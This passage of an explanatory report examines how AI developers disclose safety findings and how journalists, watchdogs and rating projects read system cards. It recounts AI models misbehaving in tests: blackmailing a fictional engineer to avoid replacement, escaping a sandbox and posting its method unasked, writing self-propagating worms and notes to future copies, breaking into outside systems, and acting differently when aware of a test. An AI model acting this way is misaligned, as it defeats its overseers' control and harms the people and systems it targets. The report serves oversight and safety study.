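Some useful facts were left out of the report with no redaction to show they were missing. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. METR learned that an automated scan of the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, though Anthropic had done a basic human review of those tasks. Anthropic also told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had flaws, and that the published score was probably too high. The public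 found out only because METR asked and then published the answers.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders can learn so little about the internal models that SB 53 exempts from public reports. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, which produces evidence the company does not control. No such evidence exists for an internal model, which may also have weaker safeguards than the public version and more power, such as permission to change code or start training runs.

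Both American state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily through February while giving it new tools. By March it could be much more capable, though no single change looked big enough to report. Officials eventually receive a summary without the test data behind it, and neither law sets up an independent way to check the summary.

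Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest four facts to publish first:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it would do about them;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards it has on the internal models;
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

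Companies have voluntarily disclosed small parts of this information. Anthropic, for example, reported that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for alignment problems before using it widely inside the company.

The missing information bears directly on severe risk. METR concluded from its work with the four companies that their internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would have been hard to shut down. Incidents involving unreleased OpenAI models have since made this concern more concrete.

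### Which gaps the reasons for secrecy cover

Developers usually reserve the right to withhold sensitive material. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to publish key evaluation materials "with sensitive information removed", which leaves Anthropic to decide what is sensitive. Some of the reasons for withholding are good, but they explain only part of what is missing.

The risk of misuse justifies keeping most questions and answers from a weapons test private. Companies also worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. They could still publish a single example with the dangerous parts removed. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI has done this before.

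Security is a good reason not to explain exactly how a company monitors its models, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection. The company can still say publicly that it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and show the results to a regulator or evaluator in confidence. Trade secrets cover things like how a company divides its computing power, or the existence of an unannounced model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish only rough figures on computing power. They also suggest that companies first tell auditors and regulators how internal models relate to public ones, then publish that information after a short delay.

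None of this explains why a company would revise its framework without saying what changed. Both versions have already been public, so listing the differences would reveal no secrets. There is also no obvious security reason to omit how long an evaluator had, who paid for the work, or how human experts scored on the same test. A company that has not settled on a numerical threshold can at least say so.

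Companies also have reason to withhold information that would embarrass them, and confidential review only partly removes that reason, because a regulator may still dislike what it sees. Charnock and colleagues take seriously a concern, which they credit to METR, that companies under pressure to publish their internal practices might stop examining them closely for fear of having to disclose what they find. That is a reason to let companies share raw findings in confidence, but they could still tell the public that a review took place and who did it.

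## Journalists

Fewer than a third of ordinary users in the survey by Smith and colleagues knew of system cards, so most people who hear about a safety finding probably learn of it from the news. Reporters have to reduce a document of 100 to 300 pages to a few hundred words, often within a day. The blackmail test that Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is an example of what reporters keep.

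### From page 27 to the headlines

Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

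Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. That is consistent with the 84%, which is the rate inside a scenario built to produce blackmail, but a reader who sees only one of the two statements will misjudge how likely the model is to blackmail someone.

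Anthropic published the card on a Thursday. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the model had attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions" after trying less drastic methods, but did not mention that the test eventually left the model only two options. Axios also quoted Apollo Research, an outside safety group, which had seen an early version of the model try to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Axios cut the rest of Apollo's sentence, which said that these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

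Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" and explained the forced choice. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, was equally alarming, but the story included the forced choice, the word "rare" and Anthropic's conclusion that the model posed no major new risk. Most of the story's quotations come from pages 22 to 27 of the card, so someone at the BBC evidently opened it. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* began by saying that the model had the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", then explained that the emails were fabricated.

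The reporting was mostly accurate below the headline, although Axios, Fortune and the BBC all left out the 84% figure. Later coverage left out more of the context. A year on, Futurism wrote that the model had "ended up blackmailing a human user" during testing, but the user was an engineer who existed only in invented emails.

Reporters could find the blackmail passage without a specialist's help, because Anthropic had listed the behaviour among the main findings at the start of its alignment chapter. When Willison posted his notes on the Sunday, he remarked that the passage had already attracted headlines. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Anthropic therefore did some of the selection for vividness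 itself, before any reporter saw the system card.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

On launch day, Axios asked Anthropic's executives about the findings at a conference. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, said that such behaviour justified thorough testing, and the executives insisted that the released model was safe. Anthropic kept the model on sale. The changelog in a later version of the card lists an added footnote, formatting fixes and corrected scores on a coding test, but no changes to the blackmail section.

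A month later, Anthropic published results from the same kind of test on its rivals' models. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The results helped Anthropic by showing that an embarrassing problem with its own model was common across the industry, and they gave the public more information.

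Anthropic then changed how it trained its models. Its *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The company had found that its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and gave models no practice at behaving well while using tools. In its experiments, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%.

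A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behavior than it sounds, because a model can be trained on scenarios that resemble the test. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic changed its conduct, but the change is hard to credit to journalists. The company knew the result before any reporter did, and it attributes the new training to what its tests found. Coverage may have added urgency, though Anthropic does not say that it did.

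Ars Technica then covered the explanation in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic traced the behaviour to text from the internet, but it also said that its own safety training had failed to remove it.

### Mythos and the sandwich

Coverage of the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026 followed a similar course. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer with restricted access to the internet, and to message the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the open internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which it had not been asked to do. Anthropic added in footnotes that the researcher had been eating a sandwich in a park when the email arrived, and that the model had not fully escaped because it had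 not shown that it could reach its own weights (the files that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems.

Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) covered four incidents from the card. It described the break-out and the posts under the label "Hack + brag" but omitted the instruction to escape.

Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* went further. Its full headline says the model bragged to the researcher "As He Ate Sandwich", although the story itself quotes Anthropic's statement that the model sent the email "as requested". The story also cites Axios for the claim that the model, "in an act of revenge", attacked another AI that was grading its work, but Axios had reported the attack without giving a motive. The Foundation offers its stories free to other publishers, so an embellishment like this can spread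 without anyone checking the card.

News outlets can also find passages through social media. On the day Anthropic published the card, an X user called page 211 the "wildest section". On that page, staff describe repeatedly sending the model "hi", and the model responding with a serial about a village called Hi-topia. ForkLog's *Anthropic restricts public access to AI model Mythos after laboratory escape* retold the episode and embedded the post. The headline also connects the restricted release to the escape, whereas Anthropic said it had limited access largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

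Some retellings kept the context. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* includes the instruction to break out.

### What gets covered

The table lists the six chapters that follow the introduction in the Opus 4 card, alongside the findings that three news stories took from them.

| Subject of chapter | Pages | Axios | Fortune | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and bias | 8 | None | None | None |
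| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 3 | None | None | None |
| Alignment | 30 | Blackmail; Apollo's warning | Blackmail; Apollo's warning; help with planning terrorist attacks | Blackmail; drastic action against users who break the law |
| Model welfare | 22 | None | None | None |
| Cheating on tasks | 13 | None | None | None |
| Weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks | 37 | Safety level only | Safety level only | None |

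All three stories mention the blackmail test, which fills less than a page. None reports a result from the longest chapter, which contains the evidence for Anthropic's decision to use stronger safeguards, including the bioweapons planning trial. Three stories are a small sample, and longer articles may have covered some of those results.

One reason may be that a safety threshold is harder to explain than an AI threatening an engineer, and easier to get wrong. Fortune reported that Anthropic had not ruled out the model reaching "the ASL-2 threshold", but the open question was about ASL-3, the next level up, which requires stronger protection against theft and misuse.

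Axios and the Daily Caller News Foundation also passed over some important admissions in the Mythos card:

- Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold the model from general release. The company chose to.
- Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.
- When Anthropic first let staff use the early versions, it did not know how risky they were.

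The first of these, which appears in a one-sentence footnote, matters most for accountability because it means Anthropic could have put a model with these hacking skills on general sale under the same framework.

Specialists choose different findings to cover than the press does. Besides the blackmail, Willison's notes on the Opus 4 card covered hijacking attacks, cheating, biology, nuclear risk and hacking. Mowshowitz's November review has separate sections on biological threats, autonomy and METR's outside testing. Analysts may also disagree with the press about which alarming finding matters. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argued in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that the headlines about hacking had drawn attention to misuse when policymakers should have been looking at the risk of losing control of such models.

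### Where safety stories start

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety stories begin with a published safety document. Examples from 2026 suggest that system cards mostly lead to stories about how models behave in tests, while stories about real incidents come from other sources.

One route to press coverage is a security failure. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that outsiders had gained access to the restricted model, reportedly by guessing its location.

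Companies also announce incidents outside the system card. Fortune learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's disclosure. In August, OpenAI staff gave more details, telling a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching more than 141,000 of its own test runs for models that had got onto the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment online. Anthropic discovered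 the break-ins only in this review, so reporters could not have learned about them from any card it published before then.

Journalists also get stories from outside groups. Some of these stories, such as a watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the grades that rating projects publish, start from disclosures. Employees who resign and people who say a chatbot harmed them can describe events that a system card would never include.

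### Whether publicity punishes candour

Publishing an embarrassing test result brings a company bad headlines that it would have avoided by not running the test. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's openness about Opus 4 but thought the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming. Users had been especially angry about a test in which the model reported wrongdoing to the authorities, and some said they no longer trusted it.

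Anthropic itself does not seem to have retreated. Within months it published the results for rival models and a new kind of document, a pilot risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions (Anthropic, 2025). The alignment chapter grew from 30 pages in the Opus 4 card to 91 in the Mythos Preview card. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing the recent incidents.

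More pages do not guarantee full disclosure, however. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the November card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated alignment audits, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The company said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

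Goldman was mainly concerned about other companies, whose record is worse. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a study that found the industry was withholding key information. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* also argued that companies were becoming less open. But the blackmail headlines could not have caused the best-known lapses, which came before them. Google was late with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April. OpenAI has since published unflattering findings of its own, including that Astra is harder to monitor.

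Developers may still withhold information to avoid bad publicity, without outsiders ever finding out. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former AI company employees who say that some safety research goes unpublished, partly for public relations reasons, but it describes this evidence as limited and anecdotal.

Coverage of alarming results can help the company that disclosed them as well as hurt it. Futurism argued that the AI industry talks up dangers to sell the solutions, and Axios ended its list of Mythos's bad behaviour with an Anthropic employee praising the model's poetry. The incentive to disclose could still be stronger, because companies get so little attention for staying silent. Fortune's story on Opus 4 gave several paragraphs to the blackmail and one sentence to the criticism of Google and OpenAI for late or missing cards.

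## Independent researchers and watchdog groups

Reporters tend to focus on the most vivid passages of a system card, so a few specialists do most of the slower work of checking it against the company's promises. They can still work quickly. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken California law, citing a note on page 29 of a system card released no more than five days earlier.

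### Who reads closely

METR has the best access of these readers. It tests models, reviews developers' risk reports, and compares their policies, as in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies. Developers let it use unreleased models and read unredacted reports, on terms the two sides negotiate each time. Donors fund METR, which has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits.

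Mowshowitz writes a newsletter that readers can support with paid subscriptions. He works mostly from the public text, comparing each card with its predecessors and with rival companies' cards, and he collects what other specialists have noticed. AI Lab Watch, a solo project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has done similar work on safety frameworks.

The Midas Project and Encode are donor-funded advocacy nonprofits with no special access. The Midas Project began with public campaigns, and its first major one pressed Cognition, a startup building autonomous coding agents, to publish a safety policy. In February 2025 the group reported that sixteen companies had fallen short of the promises they made in Seoul, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Encode concentrates on legislation, and its general counsel, Nathan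 Calvin, often argues in public about what a company's framework requires it to do.

Academics such as Stelling, Zhu and their colleagues are slower but more systematic. Universities and research grants pay for most of this work, and the researchers usually have access only to public information.

Developers' employees also read their rivals' cards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Mowshowitz recounts in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised the improvised reasoning behind Anthropic's decision to release its model. Calvin agreed with the criticism but asked why it did not apply just as strongly to OpenAI's new model.

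### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) with the model on 5 February. As a precaution, it treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced the rating on X.

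If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to tighten its own security, prevent outsiders from misusing the model and help defenders prepare. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. A model with such tendencies would be much harder to contain if it were also skilled at hacking.

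The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, this would break California law as well as OpenAI's own commitment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

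OpenAI argued that the standard did not apply, and did not claim to have met it. According to the note in the card, the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and OpenAI had always meant the safeguards to be required only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The card also described how OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months. The monitoring checked the model's actions only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

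Calvin read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. Mowshowitz reached the same view, as did Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who investigated separately. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also provides evidence from before the dispute. It reviewed the framework's 2025 version and described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This passing remark doesn't exclude a second condition, but its author had no stake in the later argument.

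OpenAI's version makes some sense as policy, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it wrote. OpenAI also had time to correct the wording, since it said in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity in the near future.

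Even if OpenAI was right about the clause, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted in the card that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

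Mowshowitz's objection seems the most damaging. He argued that if OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it. OpenAI had applied the same rule to hacking a few pages earlier in the same card. The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, which fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion.

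The card also reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found low rates of covert deception, although the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model was probably not very dangerous inside the company. The critics still have the better argument about the framework, because OpenAI promised the safeguards based on what a model could do, whether or not it seemed inclined to do it.

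California's Attorney General could have settled the legal question. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state laws but could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them at will, and requires only that they not violate the plans or lie about them.

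Mowshowitz saw two weaknesses in the law. The first was that a company that promised nothing would have faced less legal risk than OpenAI, which was in trouble partly because it had made a fairly good commitment and been honest about not meeting it. The second was that the fines were too small to matter, and he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid them. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion at about that time, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation was equivalent to 14 cents for someone with $100,000.

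### What followed

The allegation did not interrupt the release. On 9 February, the day before Nolan's story, Altman announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was reaching three widely used coding products. OpenAI promised in the card to make its intended meaning clearer in later versions of the framework.

In July, Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) still listed the misalignment safeguards among the protections that a High rating triggers, and it mentioned the autonomy condition only as an argument OpenAI had made in February. OpenAI had probably not reworded the clause by then, so the change it promised was still outstanding. The promised wording would narrow the commitment, which would address the complaint without making the model any safer.

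"So where are the safeguards now?" Johnston asked just after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly use its February defence again.

Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached "Critical", the framework's top level. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the text left room for dispute, because it refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in the Hugging Face attack may not have covered the full range. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. It said a review was under way and promised a technical report.

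In the same week, OpenAI described a different failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. These changes addressed the weakness in testing that the critics had pointed out in February, but OpenAI credited its own experience with the model, and nothing connects the changes to the complaint.

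No enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex appears in Nolan's July story. When California did sue OpenAI, in November, the suit concerned the Hugging Face attack.

### Watching for edits and broken promises

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, an online log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions leave out a lot, so a log like this is useful. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* set out the group's main findings in spring 2026.

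Some researchers and watchdog groups check compliance simply by comparing a model's score with the developer's own limit. In August 2025, a week after adopting a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

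Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found that the detailed commitments stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which she reads as voluntary. The compliance framework is legally binding and sets out levels of risk, but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Comparing two versions of the same policy would not have revealed this. If she is right, Anthropic could legally abandon most of its best-known promises.

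The group's review of a Google release shows what a reader can learn by asking questions. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". But the only published evaluations were of the older model, so they could not support a conclusion about the new one.

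The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any others. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but it did not publish them then. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

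That inference is plausible but unproven. Part of the increase in the score may also have come from the extra reasoning time, because Gallagher compared Deep Think with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro. The cause of the increase matters little for the promise, which depends on whether performance rose. Without access to Google's systems, the group could show that the public evidence was missing but could not tell whether the unpublished tests were any good.

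### Reading compared with access

A careful outsider could have made some of METR's criticisms after reading only the public text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR learned of the flaws the report left out, such as the incomplete scan of training tasks, only because it could question Anthropic.

The same difference explains why the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute never reached a conclusion. The Midas Project could compare the rating with the clause, since both were public, but it could not run the model for a week to see how autonomous it was or inspect the monitoring that OpenAI called inadequate. A reviewer with METR's access might have settled both points before the release.

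However, a company controls that access and can limit it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, after METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had examined the Hugging Face attack. The office asked why OpenAI had given the two groups data for only a limited period and whether it had denied any of their requests. It also asked whether the groups had unrestricted access to the agents' prompts and the records of how the system coordinated the agents, for the whole operation. The letter's footnotes cite an X post by Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who served as METR's technical contact.

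### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang managed safety programmes, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

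Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told her that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, including several clear violations of its information policies, but it did not say what they were.

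The three gave their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow company policy as it then stood, in an investigation so unusual that OpenAI was still writing the rules. They also wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to human monitors, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for this access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three denied leaking information about Astra's design to the press.

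OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that its work requires a high degree of trust. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The company has published no evidence of specific violations, though it may have privacy or legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak shared more than the rules allowed because he thought the investigation needed it.

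The dispute matters for outside review whichever side is right. METR depends on employees who answer its questions fully, and employees who don't know what they may disclose will probably answer less. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for staff who work with outside groups, and to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Clear rules would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its staff, so the company has good reason to write them even if it fully stands by its decision.

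### How few people do this

The same names recur throughout these disputes. Fortune quoted the Midas Project and Encode on GPT-5.3-Codex in February and went back to both in July. Mowshowitz cited the Midas Project, Calvin and Adler to support his view that OpenAI had broken its framework, and Gallagher then cited Mowshowitz and Adler to support the Midas Project's view. Adler investigated for himself and the others gave reasons, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than four independent readings would be. They also all worry about severe risks from AI, and a reader with a different outlook, such as a corporate lawyer, might have considered OpenAI's defence more sympathetically. Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no credible argument on the company's side.

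People also move between the organisations that write the documents and those that check them. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Both organisations tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Such moves make the checking better informed, because people who have run these tests know where the weak points are. But reviewers may also be judging former colleagues or possible future employers, which is a good reason for evaluation reports to disclose such ties.

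The main problem with having so few readers is that much of the work depends on particular people continuing to do it. Time is less of a constraint, since one person could keep up with several developers' cards. If the Midas Project lost its donors, its log would stop. Someone else could reconstruct part of it from web archives, but Zhu found those incomplete. Academic studies would not replace the log, because most of them describe a set of documents at one time and are not continued.

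METR would be harder to replace, because a successor would have to win the developers' trust and negotiate access again. Government testers could do some of its work. The AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a way around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards against misuse, and CAISI produced the evidence about long hacking tasks. But the public learned of both findings from OpenAI's system card.

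A profession of independent auditors would be less fragile than a handful of nonprofits, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has begun laying the groundwork for one. Gallagher doubts that auditing would be enough while companies write their own standards. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic meets its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

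## Rating projects

Rating projects score AI companies against common criteria and publish the results, so people who don't read system cards can still compare developers. The AI Safety Index is probably the best known. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published it four times since December 2024. Like the watchdogs' work, the index depends on a few people reading what the companies publish, but it reduces those readers' judgements to one letter grade for each company.

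### From documents to a letter

In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The risk assessment domain has six indicators, three about a company's own testing and three about testing by outsiders. One indicator covers controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, such as the bioweapons planning trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4. In this edition, the institute found that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model.

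The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public material such as system cards, frameworks, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom publish, including whistleblowing policies and internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, which cover all nine companies in about 85 pages, well under half the length of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card. Each reviewer read the sheets and gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. A reviewer could therefore grade a company without opening its system card, and anything the staff left out of the sheets was unlikely to affect the result.

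| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
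| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It is the industry's weakest domain.

The numbers come from the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0. Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

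Most of the gap comes from the order of the calculation. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so the letters in the table stand for more precise numbers. If three reviewers gave a company B, B and B-, its domain score would be 2.9. The method section has no rule for converting 2.9 to a letter, but the published overall grades all fit rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, became a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the institute rounds domain scores the same way, 2.9 becomes a B-, and anyone who averages the letters loses 0.2 in that domain. All nine published scores are 0.06 to 0.31 higher than the average of the company's letters, as expected if domain scores are rounded down. Outsiders can't confirm this by recalculating the scores, because the institute keeps individual reviewers'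 grades confidential.

Rounding down also makes some small changes look important. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute still lists the grade as C+ in one place in its text.

### Other ways of scoring documents

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the safety frameworks. They gave each of their 65 criteria a mark from 0% to 100% and a fixed weight, and gave four dimensions equal weight. A company earns more for writing "we will" than "we may consider". Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an average of 34%. A reader can check that average and look up the reasons for each mark, which is impossible with the AI Safety Index.

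No company scored well. OpenAI came second with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from much older industries. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could fix a good part of the shortfall.

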